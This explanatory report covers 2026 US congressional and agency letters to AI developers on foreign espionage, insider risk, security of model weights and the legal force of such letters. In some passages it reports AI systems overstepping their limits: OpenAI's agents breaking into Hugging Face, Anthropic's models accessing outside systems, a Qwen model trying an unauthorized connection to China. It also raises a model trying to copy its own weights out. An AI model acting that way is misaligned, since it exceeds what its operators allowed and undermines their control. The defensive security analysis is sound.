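# Government letters to AI developers on foreign access, hardware provenance and insider risk

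## What the letters are and what they try to protect

Governments write to AI developers to learn how the companies keep hostile states away from their models, staff, software and hardware, and occasionally to order a change. In the United States, these letters come from members of Congress and executive branch officials. On April 29, 2026, Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, and Senator Jim Banks sent nearly identical letters to the chief executives of nine companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. Among other things, the senators asked how many people have "direct or indirect privileged access to model weights", which could let them copy the models. The Office of Senator Jim Banks published the questions in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial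 Intelligence Sector* (2026).

That question uses much of the subject's vocabulary. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them can run the model. Privileged access is permission to read, copy or change sensitive assets, or to administer the systems that hold them, so an accurate count of who has it includes the engineer who maintains the storage as well as the researcher who uses it. Grassley and Banks sent an oversight letter, a written request from legislators that does not by itself compel an answer.

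A foreign adversary is a government that US law or regulation designates as hostile. Commerce Department rules list China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia, but the two senators asked almost entirely about the People's Republic of China (PRC). Only one of their nine questions extends to any "foreign-linked actor". Insider risk is the chance that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or sabotages. It includes both an employee whose relatives have been threatened by a foreign security service and one who uploads a file to the wrong place by mistake. Hardware provenance is the documented record of who designed, made, handled and maintained a piece of equipment. A developer needs a similar record for the outside code it runs. All this work falls under research security, which means protecting research from theft, covert influence and misuse by foreign states.

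### The assets and the ways to reach them

A modern AI model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers used in those multiplications. Training adjusts them until the outputs are good, often over months and on thousands of specialized chips. The developer then stores the weights as ordinary computer files. A hypothetical model with one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, would take up two terabytes. Its files would fit on a portable drive, and a connection carrying one gigabit per second could send them abroad in about four and a half hours.

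Grassley and Banks wrote that such a transfer would be "less like the PRC stealing a blueprint" and more like the theft of a finished product. A thief with a blueprint still has to build the product. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Lohn (2026) gave the example of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features on advanced chips. These machines are hard to build even from stolen designs, and keeping them running takes decades of experience that teams of engineers carry in their heads. By contrast, anyone with a model's weights, compatible software and enough suitable chips can run the model straight away, without paying for the training and outside the developer's monitoring. The developer still has its own copy, so nothing visibly goes missing, and it cannot recall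 the stolen one.

The senators' comparison has a limit. A thief cannot learn from a model's weights how it was trained, and a stolen model soon becomes outdated if the thief cannot train a successor. Training methods are therefore valuable in their own right. They consist partly of algorithms and partly of what Lohn calls tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and seldom write down. Until recently, an intruder on a company's network could not take much of this knowledge. Lohn expects that to change as businesses hand their processes over to AI agents, because doing so puts institutional knowledge into machine-readable files that a spy can copy.

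Unreleased research is also valuable because nobody outside the company can lawfully examine it. Lohn testified in April 2026, when Anthropic was withholding its model Mythos from general use, that China would have to steal the model to find out what it could do. He added that companies with such models hold backlogs of thousands of newly discovered software flaws. Until someone fixes those flaws, attackers could use them to break into other people's computers.

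The last asset is computing hardware. Feith told the House Intelligence Committee, in *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, that the leading American AI chips are roughly five times as powerful as China's best. He cited estimates that Huawei may produce only one to two percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. Lohn puts the value of smuggled chips in the billions of dollars. China's chip shortage also limits the use of stolen weights, because a stolen model can run on a modest number of chips but needs a great many to serve millions of users.

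A foreign state could reach these assets in four ways. It can recruit, pressure or plant a person who has access. It can use a model remotely, as a customer or through a false account, and train a rival model on the answers (adversarial distillation). It can tamper with chips, servers or power equipment before they reach the data center, or keep a remote connection to them afterward. And it can break in through a flaw in the developer's software, or through a vendor whose systems connect to the developer's.

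### From university grants to private companies

US research security policy grew out of concern about universities and the federal money they spend. Officials worried about programs such as China's Thousand Talents, which offered researchers abroad salaries and laboratories in return for their expertise. In January 2021 President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, which governs federally supported research and development. Under it, agencies that award grants must require researchers to disclose foreign funding, appointments and affiliations. Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science and engineering support must also certify that they run a research security program. Under White House guidance from January 2022, the program should include cybersecurity, foreign travel security, general training for staff, and training in export controls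 where they apply.

These rules are enforced through grants, so a university that ignores them risks its funding, but an AI company that pays for its research out of investment and sales often has no grant to lose. The rules are also written for laboratories that intend to publish most of their findings, and they focus on what researchers must disclose to their funder. They offer little guidance to a company whose most valuable asset is a set of files it never intends to publish.

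President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (October 2024) made it federal policy to protect the AI intellectual property of industry, universities and civil society from foreign intelligence services. The memorandum lists research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage as techniques that competitors had used. It also introduces the term "critical technical artifacts" for items that would substantially lower the cost of recreating, obtaining or using powerful AI. Model weights and some training methods fit that description.

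Biden assigned the resulting work to government bodies. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways for foreign actors to disrupt or compromise them. The committee that reviews foreign investment was to consider whether a deal would give a foreign party access to training techniques or similar secrets. This part of the memorandum offers companies "appropriate Government assistance" but does not require a certification like the one Memorandum 33 demands of universities. A legislator therefore cannot look up in a grant file how well a developer guards its weights, and a letter is one of the easier ways to ask.

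The older concern about grant-funded research has continued alongside the new one. The House Select Committee on China's *Protecting American Innovation, The Federal Research Security Enterprise* (2026) lists three witnesses for a hearing on July 15, 2026, from the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation, all of which fund research. Six days later, the House Intelligence Committee heard witnesses on the spying threat to private AI companies. Covering that hearing in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), Defense One noted that the White House had directed national security agencies to help safeguard American AI but had set up no dedicated counterintelligence framework for it. By contrast, executive orders assign the protection of quantum computing in part to the FBI and the intelligence agencies.

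### The evidence that foreign states target AI companies

The firmest evidence is a criminal case that Grassley and Banks cited in their letters. In January 2026, a jury convicted a former Google engineer of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about AI.

Published government findings about distillation carry the next most weight. On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA, 2026), which collects foreign signals intelligence and protects sensitive government networks, announced a joint advisory with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. CyberScoop reported that the three agencies concluded that Chinese companies had been systematically extracting the capabilities of American models since 2024, and that this practice forms the core of the companies' development strategy. The White House had made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios'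 *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In a joint report with the House Select Committee on China on November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". These are official conclusions about past events, not forecasts, though no jury has weighed them as one weighed the Google case. They also concern the use of models from outside, and do not establish that anyone has taken the weights.

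Most of the remaining statements from 2026 are assessments. The intelligence community's annual threat report calls China "the most capable competitor" of the United States in AI, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). That competition is a motive for theft, but the description doesn't establish whether theft has occurred.

The July 21 hearing dealt with AI companies more directly, though its opening statements also covered drones, biotechnology and foreign influence campaigns. It was part of a yearlong review of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations, according to the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairman Crawford, Rep. Stefanik Open Full Committee Hearing* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, told the committee that anyone working for China's Ministry of State Security today would be "looking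 at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, national security advisor in Trump's first term, argued that the long effort against terrorism had diverted resources from tracking the spies and researchers China tries to place in American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, agreed that the range of targets had widened to include private companies. Cilluffo based his claim on what a Chinese intelligence officer would sensibly want, which is a good argument for taking precautions, but Defense One's account of the session contains no newly disclosed theft from an AI developer.

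On December 8 the NSA itself said that foreign intelligence threats "are actively targeting" AI labs' "models, research, and people" (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency intercepts foreign communications, so it is in a position to know, and its claim deserves more weight than the opinion of a former official. But the published statement doesn't identify a foreign service, company or incident, and the agency had its own reasons to stress the danger that week. The statement appeared to respond to press reports that the NSA was weighing sweeping restrictions on cryptography research, according to the Reuters dispatch in The Straits Times, *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). The measures under consideration included requiring security clearances for sensitive AI-driven work and giving the NSA a first look at significant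 code-breaking results. The NSA denied that it was slowing technology down and said its role was to collaborate.

Neither Feith nor Lohn describes a case in which a foreign state copied a frontier model's weights, though Feith's testimony includes a stolen frontier model in a hypothetical crisis over Taiwan. Lohn is more cautious than most witnesses about China's motives. He says China had limited reason to steal American AI until recently, because its developers compete more on reach and low cost than on having the best model, and its government fears depending on foreign technology that a rival could cut off. He sees China's reasons to steal growing as the leading models become useful for breaking into computers. He adds that many likely victims are young companies that have little experience of sophisticated espionage and whose business depends on giving very large numbers of people access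 to their technology.

Witnesses have also disagreed about the remedy. At a June hearing of the House Select Committee on China, some speakers described decades of technology theft and others cautioned against broad anti-China measures (Magnier, 2026, *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*). The same disagreement arises whenever officials write to ask a developer about the nationality of its staff.

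### The main letters of 2026

Grassley and Banks wrote to companies, but much of the correspondence about foreign access and Chinese AI is between politicians and officials. IANS's *US senator warns against Chinese AI models* (2026) covers a letter in which Senator Tom Cotton urged the administration to adopt a coordinated strategy. The Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) warns that sudden, unexplained restrictions on American models could push customers toward Chinese ones. Its signatories were reacting in part to an order the Commerce Department gave Anthropic in June, which the Washington Examiner described in *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. That order is the only binding directive in the table, meaning an agency instruction that the recipient is legally required to obey.

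| Date | Sender | Recipient | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 29, 2026 | Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks | Chief executives of nine AI companies | Chinese espionage, insider risk and the security of model weights |
| June 12, 2026 | Commerce Department | Anthropic | Suspension of foreign nationals' access to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| July 29, 2026 | Senator Tom Cotton | Secretary of Commerce | American companies' growing reliance on Chinese AI models |
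| August 2026 | Senate Democrats, including Adam Schiff | Trump administration | Federal policy on limiting access to advanced AI models |

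## How to tell what a letter asks and what force it has

A company that receives a government letter needs to know who sent it and by what authority, because that determines whether the company must answer. It should first check that the letter is real. Letterheads are easy to forge, and a letter may ask for information that a foreign intelligence service would also want, such as how many people can copy a developer's model weights. The company can confirm that the letter is real by calling the sender's office, using a number from an official website rather than from the letter.

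The next step is to read the signature block, any statute or committee rule the sender cites, and whatever the sender threatens if the deadline passes. The verb alone is a poor guide to a letter's force. In April 2026, Senators Grassley and Banks wrote to nine AI companies, "we request written responses". Three House chairmen also used "request" in November, when they wrote to Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. But they added that "a subpoena will be issued" unless he accepted in writing by 8 p.m. on November 13, according to IANS's *US: House Republicans threaten former Nvidia chief executive Huang subpoena* (2026).

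### From a legislator's request to a binding order

A company that is free not to answer a letter can still be penalized for answering falsely. The general federal false-statements law (18 U.S.C. § 1001) punishes anyone who knowingly and willfully lies about a material fact in a matter before the federal government, even if they are not under oath. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison. For statements to Congress, the law covers only administrative matters, legally required filings, and investigations or reviews that a committee or other congressional body conducts under its chamber's rules.

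| Document | Must the company answer? | What can follow silence | Law on false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter from individual legislators | No | Publicity, more letters, an appeal to a committee chair | Section 1001 generally does not apply; securities law may |
| Letter from a committee chair | No | A second request, then a subpoena | Section 1001, if the committee is conducting an investigation or review |
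| Records-preservation request | No, but destroying the records may be a crime | A subpoena or other legal demand for the records | As for the sender's other letters, plus obstruction law |
| Congressional subpoena | Yes, unless the company has a valid objection | Contempt proceedings or a court order | Section 1001, and perjury law for sworn testimony |
| White House memorandum | No; it binds federal agencies | Nothing directly, though agencies may impose new conditions | Section 1001, for anything the company tells an agency |
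| Binding directive | The company must obey it | Civil or criminal penalties | Section 1001 and the issuing agency's own rules |

A member of Congress who writes alone cannot compel an answer. In a letter dated August 10, 2026, and published by Representative Greg Casar's office (2026), legislators asked OpenAI for more information about a security incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also complained that the company had not released the relevant logs. Casar is a Democrat in a House with a Republican majority, so he does not chair a committee and cannot subpoena those logs. A false answer to such a letter still carries legal risk, because legislators often publish the replies they receive, and a publicly traded company can face fraud claims from investors who relied on a materially false statement. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Google's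 parent company are all publicly traded, and all four received the April letter.

Answering a chair's letter is also voluntary, but the chair can seek a subpoena. Many House committees let the chair issue one alone. A Senate chair more often needs the agreement of the committee's senior minority member or a committee vote. *Scoop: OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley pursued OpenAI over the same break-in. Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* attributes the letters to members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee. If that subcommittee is conducting the investigation, a lie in OpenAI's reply to Hawley could be a federal crime, while the same lie told to a representative acting alone probably would not be.

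A request can lead to a subpoena threat within a week, as it did for Nvidia. On November 5, 2026, the chairmen of three House committees asked Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to attend a closed-door briefing about his dealings with an executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that buys Nvidia chips, and about Nvidia's defenses against foreign espionage, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Seek Briefing from Jensen Huang* (2026). A week later the chairmen wrote again, this time also to Nvidia's general counsel and a Commerce Department official, and threatened a subpoena, according to the committee's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026).

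Huang agreed to testify after the threat, according to CBS News' *Ex-Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang agrees to testify*. In *Jensen Huang and NVIDIA Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026), the committee wrote that he and the general counsel had "voluntarily agreed" to transcribed interviews. These interviews are recorded and usually not under oath, but Section 1001 still applies. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reported that Huang faced more than 11 hours of closed-door questions and testified under oath to the Senate Banking Committee two days later, on December 3. His Senate testimony came four weeks after the first letter.

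Companies that cooperate can still be criticized publicly. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, briefed lawmakers on their use of Chinese AI models. The joint House report of November 20 then cited all three as examples of a trend it called alarming (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

#### Requests to preserve records

A preservation request asks the recipient to keep records, not to hand them over. Its wording defines what the recipient must stop deleting. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a clear example, a letter dated November 11, 2026, though it went to the Commerce Department, the State Department and the White House rather than to a company. The senators described the records by subject: exports of Nvidia's advanced chips to China, or to anyone who might divert them there, and a reported Chinese intelligence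 operation against Huang. They gave the three offices six days to confirm in writing that they had ordered their staff to preserve the material.

A developer that receives such a request has to preserve relevant records before it decides how to reply. Suppose it overwrites its access logs after 90 days and the letter concerns an event 80 days ago. It has ten days to switch off the overwriting before it starts losing the relevant logs. Under federal law, corruptly destroying a record to keep it out of an official proceeding is punishable by up to 20 years in prison. This includes proceedings before Congress, and applies even if the proceeding has not yet begun.

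In August 2026, 15 Republican state attorneys general warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to preserve evidence about the Hugging Face break-in (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). A state attorney general can sue, and in most states can demand documents under consumer-protection law before suing. A preservation letter from one is therefore a sign that a compulsory demand may follow.

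#### Subpoenas

A congressional subpoena orders the recipient to produce documents or to testify. Willful refusal is a misdemeanor that carries one to twelve months in jail. Before anyone is charged, the committee must vote to hold the recipient in contempt, the full House or Senate must vote to refer the case, and a federal prosecutor must decide to bring it. Either chamber can also ask a court to order compliance. The recipient may object that the demand serves no valid legislative purpose or falls outside the committee's jurisdiction, and in practice the two sides often negotiate a narrower demand.

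A subpoena can ordinarily require existing documents and testimony from people who know the facts, but it doesn't require a company to write answers to questions. If a developer didn't reply to a committee's list of questions, the committee would have to demand the records behind the answers, such as the list of accounts that can read the model's weights, or call an executive to testify. Either could be more intrusive for the developer than answering the letter.

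Congress can also obtain some company information without asking the company. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the chair or senior minority member of a committee with jurisdiction request information that the Commerce Department has gathered under the act. In July 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, demanded material from the Trump administration about its enforcement of chip export controls. The committee's Democrats announced the demand in *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). A developer's answer to a senator should therefore match what the developer has told the Commerce Department or explain any differences.

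#### White House memoranda and agency orders

A presidential memorandum instructs federal agencies. It binds a private company only when an agency turns it into a regulation, a contract term or a condition on a grant, as agencies did when they applied Memorandum 33 to universities. A company can ignore the memorandum itself without breaking any law, so it has much less legal force than a subpoena, even though it comes from the president. But if an agency follows up with questions, Section 1001 applies to the answers, including those an engineer gives over the phone.

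Agencies also approach companies informally. Lotz reported that the NSA described its dealings with AI labs as "collaborating", a word that implies consent. When an agency proposes a restriction in those terms, the company should ask in writing whether the agency is requesting or ordering it, and under what law.

A binding directive can look like ordinary correspondence. Under US export rules, the Commerce Department can notify a single company that it now needs a license for a particular product or destination. Nvidia told investors in August 2022 that it had received such a notice covering two of its leading AI chips. The notice takes effect as written, without a hearing. Willful violations of export control law carry up to 20 years in prison.

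The recipient should look for the legal authority immediately, but may have to comply before finding it. The Washington Examiner reported, for instance, that Anthropic acted within hours of the Commerce Department's June 2026 order on foreign nationals' access to its models. In August, senators were still asking the administration which legal authorities it relied on to restrict access to AI models, according to a release from Senator Warner's office (2026).

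### The letters of April 29, 2026

Grassley and Banks's letters fall between a letter from individual legislators and a formal committee inquiry. In the standard text, published by Banks's office, the senators don't cite a committee rule, announce an investigation, threaten a subpoena, ask for documents or tell the companies to preserve any. But Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, whose jurisdiction under Senate rules includes espionage, and the committee announced the letters in *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards*. A company could lawfully decline to answer, but if it answers, it should assume that Section 1001 applies, since a prosecutor could argue that the chair was conducting a committee review.

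The deadline is uncertain. Banks's office gives May 26, Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* reported May 20, and the committee's announcement includes no date. Each company's deadline is the one in the signed letter it received. Anyone who hasn't seen that letter should use May 26 to judge whether a reply was late, because that date comes from a sender.

#### The evidence behind the letters

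The senators support their questions by citing the conviction of the former Google engineer and "an April 2025 report" that the standard text does not name. The best match is *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Harris and Harris (2025) of the consultancy Gladstone AI. It came out that month and covers espionage and personnel security at AI companies. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes it as "hawkish in tone" but neutral on whether the United States should start a government project to build superintelligence, meaning AI powerful enough to give the country a decisive strategic advantage over China.

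The senators take three claims from a report they do not name: that China's Ministry of State Security targets ethnic Chinese people as national policy, that the Chinese Communist Party pressures Chinese citizens and ethnic Chinese people abroad who work on frontier AI, and that those with family or money in mainland China are the most exposed. The standard text gives no example of any of them. If the source is the Gladstone report, a recipient will have trouble checking it. Harris and Harris randomized the length of the redactions in the public edition, so readers cannot tell how much is missing. The claims are plausible, but they come from a private consultancy and deserve less weight than the jury's verdict in the Google case.

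The report's warning only partly matches the senators' questions. As the senators summarize it, the warning is about ethnicity and family ties, but they ask companies to count citizens of China. That count would leave out an American citizen whose parents live in Shanghai, even though the warning applies to such a person.

### What the nine questions would bring out

Question 1 asks for the company's approach to vetting staff, detecting insider threats and monitoring people in privileged roles. A full answer would show whether the company rechecks people after hiring them and whether anyone reviews what they do with their access. But a company can satisfy the wording with a paragraph about rigorous screening and continuous monitoring that would be true of almost any large employer. A more checkable question would be how many people in privileged roles the company rescreened in the past year,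 and how many lost access as a result.

In Question 2, the senators ask which insider-threat weaknesses frontier developers share and which remedies matter most. They are asking for opinions, and a company can discuss a weakness without admitting that it has it. The answers would be most useful when compared. If seven of nine companies independently named the same gap, the senators would have evidence of a shared weakness that no company was likely to disclose about itself.

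Question 3 is whether the company currently believes it can "robustly secure" its weights and other sensitive insights against Chinese attackers and, if not, what it would need. A "yes" would be hard to disprove because "robustly" is undefined and the question is about the company's belief, so a sincere but mistaken answer would not be a lie. A "no" would be the most valuable answer the letter could get, because the company has every commercial reason to say "yes". The senators could have asked instead whether an outside team had tried to copy the weights in the past year and how far it got.

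In Question 4, the senators ask how many people have direct or indirect privileged access to the weights or to "weight-adjacent assets", and how that number has changed over time. The trend could show whether a company has tightened access as its models have grown more capable. The standard text doesn't define "indirect" or "weight-adjacent", so two companies with the same controls could report very different totals. A company that states its definitions gives the senators a number they can compare with others. Because the question is about people, the count could omit AI agents with the same access.

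Question 5 also calls for the number of Chinese nationals the company employs, the number of them with privileged access, and how the latter has changed. Dividing the number with privileged access by the total number of privileged users from Question 4 gives the share of privileged users who are Chinese nationals, provided the company defined access the same way in both answers. Even exact figures can be weak evidence of risk, which is part of the dispute over whether to request them.

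Question 6 asks which roles, if any, the company closes to Chinese nationals, which roles it considers most sensitive, and what extra screening or monitoring applies to them. "None" is a complete answer to the first part. A list of the most sensitive roles would show whether the company has ranked its exposure, for example by treating storage administrators as seriously as senior researchers. The last part, like Question 1, is easy to answer in generalities, but this is harder for a company that has named its sensitive roles.

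In Question 7, the senators ask what the company would tell the US government if it detected, suspected or reasonably assessed that a Chinese or "foreign-linked" actor had accessed or copied its weights or other sensitive information. If the company has no notification policy, they want it to say so and explain why. A useful answer names the agency the company would call, the person who decides to call it, and the number of hours allowed, instead of just promising to work closely with the authorities.

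Question 8 repeats the request for cases where the company's own model is responsible, for instance by trying to copy its weights out of the company or send sensitive information to China. Within months, models had acted beyond their operators' intent. On August 5, Banks wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about unreleased models, citing the Hugging Face break-in and Anthropic's disclosure that its models had inadvertently accessed outside systems. According to his office's *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026), several days passed before anyone identified OpenAI's model as responsible for the break-in. A policy of notifying the government within 24 hours of detection would not have helped during those days, so the answer should also cover how the company would notice its model's involvement.

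In Question 9, the senators ask what support from Congress or the government would be useful. Axios took this as a sign that they wanted to work with the companies. A specific request for support can reveal a great deal about a company's security, even though the question doesn't ask about it directly. For example, a developer that asks for government help in vetting staff implies that its own checks have limits.

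Only Questions 4 and 5 ask for counts, and none of the nine asks whether anything has gone wrong. A developer whose model weights had been stolen the previous month could describe its vetting, count its staff and set out its notification policy without mentioning the theft. It is doubtful that this omission would amount to criminal concealment, because no question asked about thefts. One more question, about how many suspected thefts or insider incidents the company had recorded in the past three years, would have covered this.

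### What the senators left out

The senators did not ask about hardware or about software dependencies, the outside code that a developer's systems run. A company could answer all nine questions fully without knowing who had assembled its servers or who could connect remotely to its data center's power equipment. If the senators had the report *America's Superintelligence Project* in mind, they chose to leave both topics out, because Harris and Harris gave hardware and software supply chains a section each, alongside the one on personnel.

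The division of work among Senate committees may explain part of this. Judiciary handles espionage, while Banking handles export controls, which is where most official concern about AI chips has come up. The split makes sense within the Senate but fits the threat less well, because an attacker can bribe a technician to plant a device as easily as an engineer to copy a file.

The questions also omit investors. A foreign shareholder with a board seat or a right to technical briefings may learn about training methods without appearing on a list of employees. Only Question 7 covers foreign adversaries other than China, and it concerns only what a company would do after someone had accessed or copied something. North Korea has placed remote IT workers in American companies under stolen identities, according to Justice Department prosecutions. Such a worker at a frontier developer would appear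 in the personnel records as somebody else, perhaps as an American, and would not show up in a count of Chinese nationals.

### Later letters on the same subjects

As of December 8, 2026, there appears to be no published letter that asks AI developers to review foreign exposure, supply chains and insider threats together. Several documents from November cover some of these topics, but they went to other recipients or had other purposes.

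The House chairmen's November 5 letter to Huang comes closest in substance. Like Grassley and Banks, the chairmen asked how a company protects itself against foreign espionage, but they began with a named contact and a specific customer, while the senators began with staff numbers. The chairmen's letter also concerned a chipmaker's own conduct and sales, so a developer that buys Nvidia's chips would learn little from it about documenting where its own servers came from.

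In a November 17 letter about software, senators told the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, about a test in which a Chinese model, Qwen, tried to make an unauthorized connection to a server in China (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). They acknowledged that the finding did not establish malicious intent. They wanted a federal task force to convene AI developers, security companies and infrastructure operators to strengthen defenses against AI-enabled attacks. A developer might therefore be invited to a meeting as a result, but the letter contains no questions for developers to answer.

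The joint House report of November 20 concerns companies that build Chinese models into their products. The House Homeland Security Committee grouped some of its recommendations under the heading "Know What Is Running". Asking a frontier developer about its software dependencies would be much like this, but none of the nine April questions does so.

In *Ramping Up Corporate Counterintelligence*, Eichensehr and Deeks (2026) urged Congress to investigate whether there are "other Nvidias", meaning important companies that are exposed to espionage and unaware of it. A letter that took up that suggestion would need to connect subjects that the 2026 letters treated separately. Its questions might include which outside technicians can enter the rooms where the weights are stored, who employs them, and who checks the equipment after they leave.

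## Counting and controlling who can reach model weights

In Question 4 of the April 2026 letters, Grassley and Banks asked how many people have privileged access, but the standard text from the Office of Senator Jim Banks doesn't define the key terms. Each company therefore has to choose its own definitions, which can change the count by a factor of ten.

People have direct access if their accounts can read or copy the weight files. People with indirect access can't open the files themselves, but their work gives them another way to reach them:

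- Some run code on machines that hold the weights in memory, and that code may be able to read the weights.
- Some administer the identity systems that decide which account can open which file, so they could grant access to themselves or someone else.
- Some service the machines and can physically touch the disks.
- Some work for a vendor that does any of these jobs.

The question also covers "weight-adjacent assets", a term that reasonably includes backups, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), and the encryption keys that unlock the weight files. A company could also include its training code, but the count would then include much of its research staff, and it should report that group separately.

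The company also needs to find every copy of the weights. The nonprofit research organization RAND (2024) lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways attackers get around a company's main defenses. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the AI safety group FAR.AI, the speaker said AI developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' laptops. Anyone who can read such a copy has direct access to the weights, whatever the permissions on the main storage system.

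### A worked count

Suppose a company has 3,000 employees, and 40 of them can read or copy the weight files. The table adds the groups with indirect access one at a time, leaving out anyone already counted in an earlier row. All the figures are invented.

| Group | People in group | Already in a row above | New people | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can read or copy the weight files | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
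| Can run code on machines that hold the weights | 230 | 34 | 196 | 236 |
| Administer identity systems | 22 | 9 | 13 | 249 |
| Service the machines | 65 | 3 | 62 | 311 |
| Work for vendors that do any of these jobs | 140 | 12 | 128 | 439 |

Adding the groups would give 497, which is too high because 58 entries are repeats. To remove them, the company needs lists of names, with one identifier for each person across its personnel records, account lists and vendors' staff lists. An engineer with both an ordinary and an administrator account counts once, and a shared account counts as everyone who can log in to it. Some AI agents run under an engineer's account and have the same access, so the company should list them separately, along with the people who can instruct them.

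The company could truthfully answer 40, 249 or 439. The first number covers people who can open the files, the second adds those who could reach them through software, and the third adds those who could reach them through the hardware or a vendor. Of the 439, 299 are employees, or about one in ten of the workforce. The other 140 work for vendors, so counting them as employees would wrongly raise the share to 15 percent.

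A useful answer would give the total, a breakdown, and the date of the count. In this example, 40 employees have direct access, 259 more have indirect access, and 140 vendor staff have some kind of access. The answer would also make clear whether the count includes people who can request temporary access, for instance to repair an outage. If 70 more engineers can get such access with a manager's approval, a count of standing permissions would omit them.

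The senators also asked how the number had changed. Suppose 90 people at the same company had direct access a year earlier, and the company then moved 50 of them to software that lets them run the model but not copy it. Direct access has fallen by more than half, but the total under the broad definition hasn't changed because all 50 can still run code beside the weights. The move probably made theft harder, and the company can fairly take credit for it if it reports both numbers. It should also recalculate the earlier figures whenever it changes a definition, so that the change in definition isn't mistaken for a change in security.

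### The controls a letter expects to hear about

The count shows how many people a company has to trust. In Questions 1 and 6, the senators asked what the company does to justify that trust. They named vetting, monitoring and insider-threat detection, but a full answer would also cover limits on what staff can do and what happens when they leave.

Vetting before hiring usually means confirming an applicant's identity, checking past jobs and criminal records, and asking about outside work and financial interests. It can stop someone who applies under a false name or hides a second employer. But someone with a clean record when hired can run into debt, come under pressure or receive a tempting offer years later. A second check before promotion to a sensitive role catches some of these changes, though it works poorly if it relies only on what the employee chooses to disclose.

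Least privilege means giving people only the permissions their current work requires. It limits what a dishonest employee can take and what an outsider can do with a stolen password. It tends to weaken over time because people change teams and keep their old permissions. Suppose the invented company's logs show that only 23 of the 40 people with direct access used it in the past 90 days. The other 17 could probably lose it without affecting their work. According to RAND, most work with a model doesn't require flexible access to the full weights, so AI developers can give researchers restricted software that makes copying difficult.

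Some people need direct access to model weights. A company can require a second person's approval before anyone copies the weights or changes who can reach them, so that one dishonest employee or one stolen account is not enough to do either. This control fails if the two people work together, if the second person approves every request without reading it, or if a single administrator can switch off the requirement.

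Limiting outbound data slows the theft of model weights because the files are so large. If the company caps outbound traffic at ten megabits per second, sending a two-terabyte model abroad takes about 18 days instead of a few hours. A system that serves customers can't block outbound traffic entirely, because it has to send them the model's answers. The cap only delays a theft, so someone has to watch for unusual traffic during those 18 days. It does little to protect a document that describes a training method, since that file may be smaller than a photograph.

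Logs record who opened, copied or changed what. They deter some people and let investigators reconstruct a theft, but they don't stop one. They are useless if the company deletes them before anyone suspects a problem, and unreliable if the administrators they cover can edit them.

Behavioral monitoring looks for activity that is unusual for a person or a role, such as large downloads at night. Its main weakness is false alarms. Suppose one of the 439 people in the example is stealing, and the system flags 90 percent of thieves and 2 percent of honest users in a month. It will probably flag the thief, but it will also flag about nine honest people. A company that treats every alert as proof of guilt will wrongly accuse most of the people it investigates, but if it gets used to dismissing alerts, it may also dismiss the thief's.

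When someone leaves, the company should close their accounts, collect their devices and badge, and review what they copied in the preceding months. These steps prevent theft after departure and can uncover earlier theft. They come too late if the person has already sent the material abroad, and they can't erase what the person remembers.

The most informative replies include figures on how these controls work, such as how many access requests the second approver refused last year or how many hours usually pass before an employee who resigns loses access to the weights.

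### The theft at Google

Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer whose conviction Grassley and Banks cited in their letters, stole from a company that had many of these controls. Google hired him in 2019 to work on software for the data centers where it trains and runs AI models. According to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the jury found that he stole trade secrets about Google's custom AI chips, its systems for running large numbers of graphics processors, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. He also took designs for a network card, but no model weights.

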